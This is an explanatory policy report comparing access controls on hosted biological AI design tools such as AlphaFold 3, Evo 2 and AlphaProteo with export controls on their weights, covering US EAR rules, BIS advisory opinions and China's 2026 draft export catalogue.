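# Controlling who may query hosted biological AI models, compared with controlling the export of the models

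## What is a hosted biological model, and what crosses a border when someone uses one?

Biological AI models predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Developers train them on protein sequences, protein structures and whole genomes. Drug companies and university laboratories use them to look for medicines, vaccines and enzymes. Biosecurity experts worry that a small group of these models could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and governments have begun to consider who should be able to use that group, and from where.

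A biological AI model is a set of files, and a government can require a licence before anyone sends those files abroad. Export controls, the rules on moving sensitive goods, software and technical information across borders, developed around transfers like this. But many users never receive the files. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps the files on its own servers, users send queries over the internet, and only the answers come back. A government can try to control a hosted model by deciding who may query it.

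### What the tools do

The models at issue are more narrowly called biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules, sequences or their functions. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) includes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape into which a protein folds, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Chatbots raise a related worry, that their plain-language advice could help someone cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to general-purpose models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A design tool typically takes in a sequence or a structure and returns a sequence, a structure or a score,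 rather than advice.

Designing a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, is one example. VEGF-A is a human protein involved in cancer and the complications of diabetes, and a molecule that binds it tightly might be the start of a drug. A researcher gives the design system the three-dimensional structure of VEGF-A and marks where on its surface the binder should attach. The system returns a candidate protein designed to fit there. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024) describes a system that works this way, trained on the public archive of measured protein structures and more than 100 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. The company tested AlphaProteo on eight targets. For seven, including VEGF-A, some candidates bound strongly in the laboratory; for one viral protein, 88% of them did. AlphaProteo failed on the eighth,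 a protein involved in rheumatoid arthritis. These are the developer's own figures, but research groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London checked some of the stronger binders and confirmed that they attached much as predicted.

The candidate is still only information, and someone has to make the protein and test it. Binding is an early test. BioPharm International (2026), reporting on a later set of protein-design models, noted that a plausible binder must still prove manufacturable, stable, specific and acceptably safe.

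In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, Carter and Butchello (2026) stress that many of these tools contribute little to biosecurity risk. The lowest of their four risk levels includes a model that only predicts whether two proteins will interact. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on what different variants do. The same knowledge can be useful and dangerous, since a tool that tells vaccine researchers how readily an emerging virus might spread could also help someone choose a more harmful variant.

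Moulange and colleagues identified two ways such tools could add to the danger. Accurate prediction would reduce the number of experiments a weapons programme needs, and design could produce agents more harmful than known ones. In 2023, they wrote that there was no public record of anyone using a design tool to cause harm. They expected the first risk to come from well-resourced and technically competent actors, since making and delivering a biological agent remains hard.

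Many protein designers think the concern is misplaced. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, reports that several of them argued at a January 2025 workshop that a design on a computer is not a hazard until someone builds it, and that finding one that works takes extensive screening. Rivera accepts this for now but doubts it will stay true, because better models would leave fewer candidates to test. Rivera also argues that it is safer to notice a threat at the design stage than after someone has made it. The disagreement is largely about how fast the tools will improve, and it affects how much inconvenience to scientists a control on the tools can justify.

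### How developers release them

Carter and Butchello divide a model into code, training data and weights. The code sets out the model's architecture, and the weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has both the code and the weights can run the model without its maker. Someone with the code and the data but no weights could train an equivalent, given enough computing power. If training is expensive, a developer who publishes only the code and data may therefore still limit how many people have a working model.

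The most open developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, does this with Evo 2, a model of DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits use, modification and redistribution. People often call such a model open source, but Rivera prefers "open weights", because many developers who release weights do not release their training data or methods. Users with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. For instance, a laboratory might fine-tune a general protein model on its measurements of one family of enzymes.

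AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules around them. Google DeepMind has published the code, but anyone who wants the weights must apply for them, and the *AlphaFold 3* page states that the company grants access at its sole discretion. On the *AlphaFold 3* request form, applicants give their name, country of residence, non-commercial organisation and that organisation's country. Each file the company sends contains an identifier unique to the request. The recipient may share the file within the organisation, subject to limits, but not outside it.

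A developer can also keep the weights and sell or give away the model's outputs. Users usually reach a hosted model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send queries and receive outputs. Carter and Butchello cite ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale offered through an API, with a smaller version released openly for academic research. Developers can also provide access through a web page. AlphaFold Server lets anyone with a browser run AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial research. It offers a narrower choice of small molecules than the downloadable version, and EMBL-EBI, Europe's bioinformatics institute, explains in its course on the service that users have a daily quota of jobs.

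Some APIs also allow fine-tuning. The user uploads data, the provider runs the extra training, and the adjusted weights stay on the provider's machines. This gives the user much of what a download would. It also weakens any earlier safety assessment by the provider, because the fine-tuned model differs from the one it assessed. Carter and Butchello therefore want providers to monitor fine-tuning too.

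The most closed arrangement is use by selected partners. Google DeepMind announced a "phased approach" to sharing AlphaProteo at its launch and has followed that pattern since. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026), the company offered its latest vaccine design systems to trusted researchers, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs set up a unit to apply its own drug design engine for governments and non-profit bodies during outbreaks. Isomorphic's partners may receive only the designs and never operate the model.

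Developers also sometimes release the weights of a model they first offered only as a hosted service. AlphaFold 3 launched in May 2024 as a web service only, and its weights became available to academics that November, according to an update to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Independent groups have since built their own versions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Restricting one developer's weights therefore works only for a limited time if others can reproduce what the model does.

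### What it takes to train one and to run one

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models are expensive but ordinary equipment for a university computing centre. For AlphaFold 3, the guide Intro to Bioinformatics Software lists a single NVIDIA GPU and up to a terabyte of disk space, most of it for genetic databases. NVIDIA's *Supported Hardware* page for OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, also specifies one GPU, with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. The largest version of Evo 2 is more demanding. Its installation notes on PyPI, the public index of Python software, specify a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The version with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) can run without a Hopper GPU.

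| Tool | What it does | Release terms | Size and training | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures of molecular complexes | Open code; weights on request, non-commercial only; free non-commercial web server | — | One GPU; an 80 GB A100 or H100 handles large inputs |
| AlphaProteo | Designs protein binders | Phased sharing with partners (2024 announcement) | Over 100 million predicted structures in the training data | — |
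| ESM3 | General protein model | API; smaller open version for academic research (January 2026) | — | Through the API, the provider's |
| Evo 2 | Analyses and generates DNA | Open weights, Apache 2.0; also a hosted API | Up to 40 billion parameters; nearly 9 trillion DNA letters | Hopper GPU for the largest version |
| OpenFold3 | Predicts structures of molecular complexes | Packaged by NVIDIA to run on the user's machine | — | One GPU, 48 GB or more |
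| RoseTTAFold | Predicts protein structures | Open weights | 130 million parameters; at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations | — |

*A dash marks a cell with no confirmed figure.*

RoseTTAFold, an older kind of tool, took so little computing power to train that training compute looked like a poor target for regulation. Moulange and colleagues calculated that eight 2017-model GPUs could train it in four weeks, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023 prices. The training used less than a two-hundredth of the 10²³ operations above which a US executive order, then in force but since rescinded, required developers to report biological models. Evo 2, which NVIDIA calls the largest AI model for biology to date, has about 300 times as many parameters as RoseTTAFold.

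Growth of this sort could mean that only a few well-funded organisations can build the largest models, but it does much less to limit who can run them. Nearly all the expense is in training, and anyone who receives the weights can run the model on a good university computer without paying for that training. The weights are therefore the natural thing to guard, and their loss is hard to undo.

### The layers of the cloud

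A user without such a computer can rent one in the cloud. The kinds of cloud rental differ in what the owner of the machines can see.

The most basic form of hosting is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a cloud company rents out computers and the customer installs whatever software it likes. For example, Apheris, a company that supplies software for drug discovery, names a particular type of Amazon machine as a cost-effective way to run OpenFold3. Amazon ordinarily knows who holds the account, what type of machine they rented and how many hours it ran. It does not need to know that the customer is predicting protein structures, or which ones.

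On a managed platform, the operator maintains the machines and supporting software, and the customer picks a model from a catalogue or supplies their own. The operator will usually know which model is running. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, stores weights for download and also links to companies that will run some of the models on request. At one point, its page for the 7-billion-parameter version of Arc Institute's *Evo 2* showed about 1,500 downloads in a month and no company offering to run it, so the site offered that model only as a download.

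With a finished model service, such as AlphaFold Server or a commercial API, the customer installs nothing. The provider runs the model, receives every query and produces every output. This is the only arrangement in which someone other than the user routinely has access to the biological content of the work, so it is the only one in which a provider can easily refuse one request and accept the next.

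### The same task, done twice

Evo 2 can be downloaded or used through an API. Suppose a university laboratory in Brazil wants new versions of a gene from baker's yeast, hoping to get a better enzyme for brewing.

In the first case, the laboratory downloads the model's code and weights from public sites, without filling in a form or getting anyone's approval. If each of the 40 billion parameters takes up two bytes, the weights come to about 80 gigabytes, and they cross into Brazil once. The researchers then run the model locally, so neither the query nor the output leaves the building. They enter the opening stretch of the yeast gene, the model generates continuations, and they choose some to make and test. The laboratory can also fine-tune the model on its own collection of yeast genomes or give a copy to another group, and neither Arc Institute nor any American authority would be notified.

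In the second case, the laboratory uses the version that NVIDIA hosts. Visitors to NVIDIA's *evo2-40b* page can enter a DNA sequence, adjust some settings and generate a result. Software can do the same through an API, which is free for development work but limits the rate of requests. The laboratory sends the yeast sequence, about a kilobyte for a thousand DNA letters, to NVIDIA's server, which returns a new sequence of similar size. The weights stay on the server. Each further design requires another query to cross the border, and NVIDIA can record, delay or refuse it.

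| | Weights downloaded | Hosted API |
|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | Cross once, to the user's country | Stay on the provider's server |
| Query | Stays in the laboratory | Crosses to the provider each time |
| Output | Stays in the laboratory | Crosses back each time |
| Data for fine-tuning, where offered | Stays in the laboratory | Crosses to the provider; the fine-tuned weights stay there |

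Either way, the laboratory ends up with much the same thing, a DNA sequence it can send to a company for synthesis.

Real arrangements are often more complicated. The Brazilian group might download the weights and run them on a rented machine in Ireland. The weights would then go to Ireland, queries and outputs would pass between Ireland and Brazil, and the company renting out the machine would have no part in the biology. A model that customers query through an API may even be running on their own machines. NVIDIA also supplies Evo 2 as a container, a software package that customers run themselves and that answers queries just as the hosted version does. A scientist would notice almost no difference between the two, but the container automatically downloads the weights when it starts, according to NVIDIA's catalogue (NVIDIA, 2025), so the whole model is transferred to the customer's machine.

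When a developer releases model weights on request, it can at least count the copies that cross a border. The University of Hong Kong tells its researchers to request and download their own copy of the *AlphaFold 3* weights and to use no other. Boston University, whose researchers follow the same procedure, says approved users receive an emailed link to a Google Drive folder. Google then knows who has a copy and in which country, but it does not learn from this process what they do with it.

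Outputs also cross borders, and more freely than anything else. Google forbids users of AlphaFold 3 to train a similar structure-prediction model on its outputs, which makes sense only if enough outputs could partly substitute for the weights. A provider that keeps the weights in its own country but answers unlimited queries from abroad still lets some of the model's capability out.

### Transfer and access

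A transfer control is a rule that applies when someone sends or releases an item to someone else. An access control limits who may use a model that stays where it is, and on what terms.

A model's weights need to be transferred only once, so whoever wants to prevent the transfer has to act beforehand. Rivera writes that once weights are public, there is no effective way to monitor or control their use, because anyone can make a private copy and users can remove the developer's built-in protections. Carter and Butchello add that the developer can no longer recall such a model. The identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file might help Google trace a leak, but Google could not use it to get the file back.

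With access control, a provider can check users, decide whether to answer each query, watch for odd patterns of use, and close accounts. Carter and Butchello would therefore let a developer apply lighter conditions to an API than to a download of the same tool. For example, anyone could use a model at their second risk level through an API, but only identifiable, legitimate users could have the files. They also think an API brings in more people, since users do not need the hardware to run the model or as much expertise.

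Rivera is less persuaded, because academic groups make many of these tools and cannot afford to run a service for each one, and because scientists who want to improve a model need its weights. He concludes that managed access is probably the wrong measure for current design tools, though later ones may merit it. Much of the dispute depends on what legitimate users need. Hosting hinders research little if most of them only want answers, but it hinders research a good deal if many want to examine and modify the model, and fine-tuning through an API makes up for only some of that loss.

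Each control can also fail without the other. If NVIDIA vetted every user of its hosted Evo 2, a person it turned away could still download the same model from Hugging Face. A licence requirement on exporting weights does not by itself restrict queries to a model whose weights stay on the server. It would stop a researcher abroad from obtaining the weights to study, but not from sending the model ten thousand queries.

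## How do export controls work when the software itself moves?

In the United States, a company that wants to send model weights abroad has to check the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. They mainly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

### The licensing test

The EAR apply only to items, which can be commodities (physical products), software, or technology, which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A DNA synthesiser is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the know-how for building one is technology. Services are not items, so the EAR do not cover the time an American biologist spends advising a client abroad, although they might cover the technical files she sends.

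The item must also be subject to the EAR. The regulations cover nearly everything inside the United States, items of American origin wherever they are, and some foreign products. These foreign products include certain products of a foreign factory that is itself the direct product of specified American technology. The regulations do not cover items that another department exclusively controls, such as the defence articles that the State Department regulates.

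The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 2D352, in which the letter A stands for equipment, D for software and E for technology. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries to see whether the destination needs a licence. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence.

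The recipient and the purpose still matter for EAR99 items. An exporter needs a licence to send most of them to an embargoed country such as Cuba or North Korea, or to many of the companies and people on the government's restricted lists. An exporter also needs a licence, whatever the destination, if they know the recipient will use the item to make chemical or biological weapons. This rule could cover a dangerous biological model that isn't on the control list, but it depends on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans.

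Even if an export would normally need a licence, an exception may remove the requirement. One exception, known as TSR, lets some technology and software go to a large group of countries if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it on to certain others. If no exception covers the export, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence.

### What counts as a transfer

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including by email. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A Brazilian laboratory that received controlled weights from the United States and sent them on to Chile would be making a reexport and could need an American licence, even if no American took part in the reexport.

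Technology can also reach a foreigner without crossing a border. A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting an item, or through conversation or documents. BIS treats a release inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Boston laboratory that shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese researcher may therefore need a licence for China, even if the code stays in the laboratory. American permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

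The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, which people can read, but not the compiled code that a computer runs. Model weights don't fit neatly into either group, because they are a long list of numbers that means little to a reader but is not a compiled program. When BIS controlled some weights in 2025, it classified them as technology by giving them a classification number with an E. Sharing them with a foreign engineer in California could then have been a deemed export.

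### Why publication takes a model out of the system

Unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once it is published, which under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* means that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library, or distributing it freely at an open conference is enough, and no prior approval is needed. According to BIS, a neighbouring provision also excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

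Open weights therefore fall largely outside American export controls. For example, BIS has no ordinary basis under the EAR for requiring a licence when someone in Beijing downloads Evo 2. AlphaFold 3's weights, however, are probably not "published" in the legal sense, even though many academics have them, because Google limits who may have them and pass them on. They could still be outside the EAR, since Google DeepMind is based in London and the regulations would apply only if the file had a sufficient connection to the United States.

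The exclusion also covers some sharing before publication. Researchers can send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors and journal reviewers, provided they intend it to become public if a journal accepts it. The exclusion might therefore cover weights that accompany a paper, but it would not cover weights that a company means to keep secret.

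There are two exceptions, both for files that a machine can use directly. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files on the internet that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. BIS could in principle write a similar exception for the weights of the most dangerous biological models. That would give it grounds to act against someone who posted such a file, and might deter people from posting one, but it would not retrieve the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that are hard to go around.

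### The nearest biological precedents

BIS already controls one kind of software that turns a digital sequence into physical DNA. Its final rule in the Federal Register (2021) added ECCN 2D352, which took effect on 5 October 2021. The entry covers software designed for certain listed machines that synthesise or assemble DNA and RNA, if the software is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". BIS had found that someone with this software and a suitable machine could generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring controlled organisms or genetic material. The rule also controls the technology for developing such software.

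BIS proposed the control in November 2020. The Australia Group agreed to the same control after a meeting in May 2021. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. Germany is a member, so an American company can generally send the software there without a licence, but it needs one for China. The TSR licence exception is not available. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 15 more licence applications.

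Biological design tools produce the sequences that synthesisers then make, but most of these tools fall outside 2D352, which covers only software designed for the listed machines. Evo 2, for example, can write a new gene but does not run a synthesiser. A company that built a design model into its synthesiser's operating software would find it harder to argue that the model falls outside the control.

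One of the four commenters on the proposal objected to the words "capable of", arguing that an exporter might not know a product could do something it was neither designed nor commonly used for. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed to generate pathogens would be far too narrow and would leave out tools that someone could exploit. Both arguments would be stronger for a control on AI models. The maker of a synthesiser program can usually list its functions, but a developer may need extensive testing to learn whether a protein model can design a toxin, and may still miss something. Hardly anyone designs a general protein model for harmful purposes, so a control limited to models designed for harm would cover very few of them.

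Another commenter said that the "emerging technologies" law BIS was using allowed controls on technology but not on software. BIS rejected this, reading "technologies" to include software and commodities. On that reading, whether model weights count as software or technology would matter little to BIS's authority under that law.

In January 2025, BIS extended its controls to machines that produce training data. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule covers high-parameter flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of single cells at once, and certain mass spectrometers specially designed for studying proteins on a large scale. BIS moved these instruments into a new entry, ECCN 3A069, and put the technology for developing or producing them in 3E069. BIS worried that the instruments quickly generate large biological datasets, which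 could be used to train AI systems for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. It specifically mentioned that biological design tools could make biotechnology more useful to a hostile military.

Under this rule, allies and partners can still buy the instruments freely, while purchases by China and Russia face strict review, according to *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The brief welcomed the controls and called for the government to go further. The rule can slow a laboratory that needs to make new measurements, but it does little to stop one that trains on public data, as AlphaProteo's developers did.

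### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The first American control on model weights came in the same month, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger rule on AI chips. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. It added ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that this entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

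BIS made an exception that allowed companies with headquarters in certain allied and partner countries to receive the weights, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. BIS also extended its controls to some closed models produced abroad.

BIS also recognized that a customer could train a model on rented computers and then move the weights abroad. The amending text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, added a warning sign to BIS's guidance for exporters. A cloud company should be alert when helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer that had its headquarters, or whose parent company had its headquarters, in certain countries. The warning still concerned the weights, not the queries customers might later send to the finished model.

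The control never had much practical effect. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025, the month in which most of the duties were to begin, Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The entry stayed on the control list until a rule of 19 November 2026 removed it, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That left the list with no entry specifically for model weights. The 2026 rule also tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips that data centres use to serve Chinese companies remotely.

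### China's Announcement No. 48

China moved in the other direction a month earlier. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

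China's draft export controls would require a licence to export the weights, important intermediate versions, source code and other core technology of certain large AI models. According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the rules would cover a model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on specified public evaluations. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, both general-purpose models, as examples at the two-trillion-parameter mark.

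China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that the test for a technology export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, in a question-and-answer statement reproduced by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would be a technology export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud might get an automatic licence. Offering the model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting its technology.

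China treats open weights differently from the United States. The exclusion in its export rules covers only technology that is already public, so National Law Review concludes that a developer releasing a covered model for the first time would still have to go through an export procedure. The practical difference may be small, because MOFCOM promises automatic licensing for open-source releases. But the Chinese government would learn of a release beforehand, whereas an American developer can generally post unclassified weights without telling BIS.

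Under the draft, Chinese exporters have had to register since 16 October before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Exports already under way must also be registered. The requirement applies when ownership of the technology passes abroad, when a company licenses it for use abroad, and when a foreign party takes control of its owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no such interim registration system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

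The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still described the new entries as a draft and the registration duty as in force. MOFCOM intends registration to continue until the revised catalogue takes effect.

No entry in National Law Review's account mentions a biological AI model. The biomedical entries cover gene and cell therapies, drugs made from small pieces of RNA, and pathogens. The pathogen entry would prohibit the export of technology for specified kinds of genetic modification and for gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new abilities. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model for that purpose might have to consider whether the model's weights count as pathogen technology.

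Export controls might also depend on training data. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would restrict large models whose developers trained them on China's "important data", which The Straits Times describes as information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, among other things. Unpublished pathogen data could plausibly qualify. Exemptions include data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public, and it is unclear whether a biological model of modest size would count as a "large model". Still, the rule would consider a model's training data as well as its size, which suits biology better than considering size alone.

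### Measuring biological models against the thresholds

The American and Chinese computing thresholds were both 10²⁶ operations, and published biological models are far below that. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per unit of training data. For the largest Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion DNA letters, this gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2% of the threshold. The estimate is rough because the rule comes from a different kind of model, but Evo 2 would still be below the threshold if the true figure were several times higher.

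| | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (January 2025 to November 2026) | More than 10²⁶, closed weights only | No test |
| China's draft (October 2026) | At least 10²⁶ | Or at least 2 trillion |
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2 × 10²⁴ (estimate) | 40 billion |
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 130 million |

Evo 2 would need about 50 times as many parameters to meet the Chinese size test. RoseTTAFold used less than 1/250,000 of the computing set by either threshold. Even when 4E091 was in the regulations, a company could have sent the weights of an Evo 2-sized model abroad without coming near its threshold.

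A lower computing threshold for biology is possible. The reporting threshold for biological models in the rescinded executive order was a thousand times lower, and Evo 2 is well above it. But computing is a weak guide to biological danger, because even a small model can have the features that put a tool in Carter and Butchello's highest risk level. The advantage of a computing threshold is that developers know the figure before they export anything. A rule about capabilities or training data would fit the danger better, but it would bring back the uncertainty that the commenter on 2D352 complained about.

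### One model in three places

Suppose a company in Boston has trained a 10-billion-parameter protein-design model on public protein structures and its own laboratory measurements. Nobody outside the company has the weights.

The weights are an item, most likely technology, and they are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States and unpublished. They are probably EAR99, because no entry on the control list fits them. ECCN 4E091 no longer exists, and 2D352 does not apply because the model does not run a synthesiser. The classification could change if the company trained the model specifically to improve a listed virus, because ECCN 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing certain controlled genetic material. Weights could arguably count as such technology, but that would be difficult to argue for a general protein designer.

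Emailing the weights to a partner in Brazil is an export. Because the weights are EAR99 technology, the company probably needs no licence unless the partner is on a restricted list or the company knows of a weapons purpose. The same is true of an email to an ordinary university in China, so the current list does little to stop a biological model from moving. Giving the file to a Brazilian engineer in the company's Boston office would be a deemed export to Brazil, which would probably not need a licence either.

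If the company posts the weights on a public site and lets anyone redistribute them, the weights count as published and are no longer subject to the EAR. People in any country can then download them, and the EAR does not require the company to identify those people. If the download page instead requires approval and forbids sharing, the weights remain subject to the EAR, and each approved download from abroad is an export.

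The result is less clear when foreign customers query a model whose weights stay on a server in Boston. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This advice concerned rented computers, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a hosted model, at least if its answers contain no controlled technology. Since June 2026, however, the Commerce Department has claimed that a foreigner's access to a hosted model can be an export.

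If a company moves a model's weights to a data centre in Ireland, it has exported them to Ireland, even if its customers only use the model through an API. Giving a foreign colleague a login that opens the weights file can also count as releasing the weights, but giving them an account that only lets them submit protein designs does not obviously release anything.

| What the company does | Does an item move? | Licence under the EAR (assuming EAR99) |
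|---|---|---|
| Emails the weights abroad | Yes, an export | Usually none; needed for embargoed countries, many restricted parties and known weapons uses |
| Posts them for anyone to copy | Yes, but they are now published | None; no longer subject to the EAR |
| Keeps them on a US server and answers queries | The weights do not | None on BIS's older reasoning; disputed since June 2026 |

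## Is querying a model on a foreign server an export?

For most of the past 15 years, American exporters could be fairly sure that letting someone use a program on a company's server, without giving them a copy, was not an export of the program. BIS explained this in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions about particular situations. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two general-purpose AI models. It dropped the requirement within three weeks, but lawyers still disagree about whether it had the power to impose it.

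### Three opinions on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that the EAR do not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The EAR can still apply to anything the provider does send, so supplying customers with a connection program that is not publicly available, or with an unpublished manual, can be an export.

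BIS also had to decide who is responsible when a customer retrieves results from a provider's machines. Under the EAR, the exporter acts with the authority of a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS considered the customer to be that party, so a provider does not become an exporter when a foreign customer downloads its own results, and does not have to ask customers for their nationality.

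In January 2011, BIS applied the same reasoning to a provider's own staff. Foreign technicians at an American cloud company may be able to see customers' controlled files, which would normally raise the question of a deemed export. BIS concluded that the provider needed no licence for these technicians because it was not the exporter of its customers' data, according to Latham & Watkins' guide for cloud companies, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The law firm adds that the opinions deal with providers' duties. A customer who puts a controlled file where foreign technicians can read it might still be responsible.

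The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinion closest to the case of a hosted biological model is *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014). It concerned an online store whose customers ran applications on the store's server instead of downloading them. BIS reasoned that no one exports the software when a foreign customer sends data to a server in the United States and receives the processed data back. The applications included encryption programs that some foreign governments needed a licence to receive, but BIS found no basis for requiring one when those governments only used the programs on an American server. It also remarked that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when.

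The result looks odd in one respect because, according to Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a foreign customer who runs a program such as Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would a downloaded copy. The difference appears later, for example when the provider closes the account and the customer can no longer run the program on the server.

Under BIS's 2014 reasoning, the Boston company does not export its protein-design model when a Brazilian laboratory sends it a target structure and gets back a design. The same should be true if the company first exports the weights to a server in Ireland, because BIS said then that no reexport takes place when foreign governments use software on a server abroad.

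The opinions left BIS able to restrict some cloud services. In 2009, BIS warned that a separate rule applies to services as well as items. An American needed a licence to provide any service that they knew would directly help someone make biological weapons anywhere in the world. Knowing included being aware that this was highly probable. The rule now seems to be broader. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes it as covering any service that an American knows may assist or benefit the development of such weapons.

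The importance of this rule depends on what the provider can see. BIS wrote its 2009 opinion on the understanding that providers could not see the programs their customers ran. A company that hosts a protein-design model sees every query, so it is far more likely to learn that a customer has a weapons purpose, and it has less excuse for missing it.

BIS did control remote use in one small area. A licence exception let companies export certain computers and software on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. In 2009, BIS decided not to apply this condition to cloud services in which a customer's work might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. If BIS ever required a licence to move a biological model's weights to a data centre abroad, it could presumably attach a similar condition limiting who could query the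 model there.

### What the query and the answer contain

The 2014 opinion concerned a program that processed data the customer supplied. A generative model can give a customer technical information the customer did not already have, which makes BIS's remark about exporting technology more important.

The EAR define technology by its content, so information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item can count as technology whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore concludes that an AI model's answer can be a controlled export even if the model itself stays where it is. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the EAR control proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza and the toxin ricin. If a hosted model gave a foreign user a new method of this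 kind, its answer could be an export of technology.

Design tools are harder to classify than chatbots. A chatbot might describe a production method in words, much like the documents that export officials are used to. A design tool might return the sequence of an altered toxin, or a score suggesting that one variant of a virus binds to human cells more tightly than another. The sequence could well be information needed to develop a controlled agent, and the score might be too. Just Security found no authoritative guidance from BIS on any model outputs. Most design work, such as designing a new binder for VEGF-A, would not raise this question because it has nothing to do with controlled agents.

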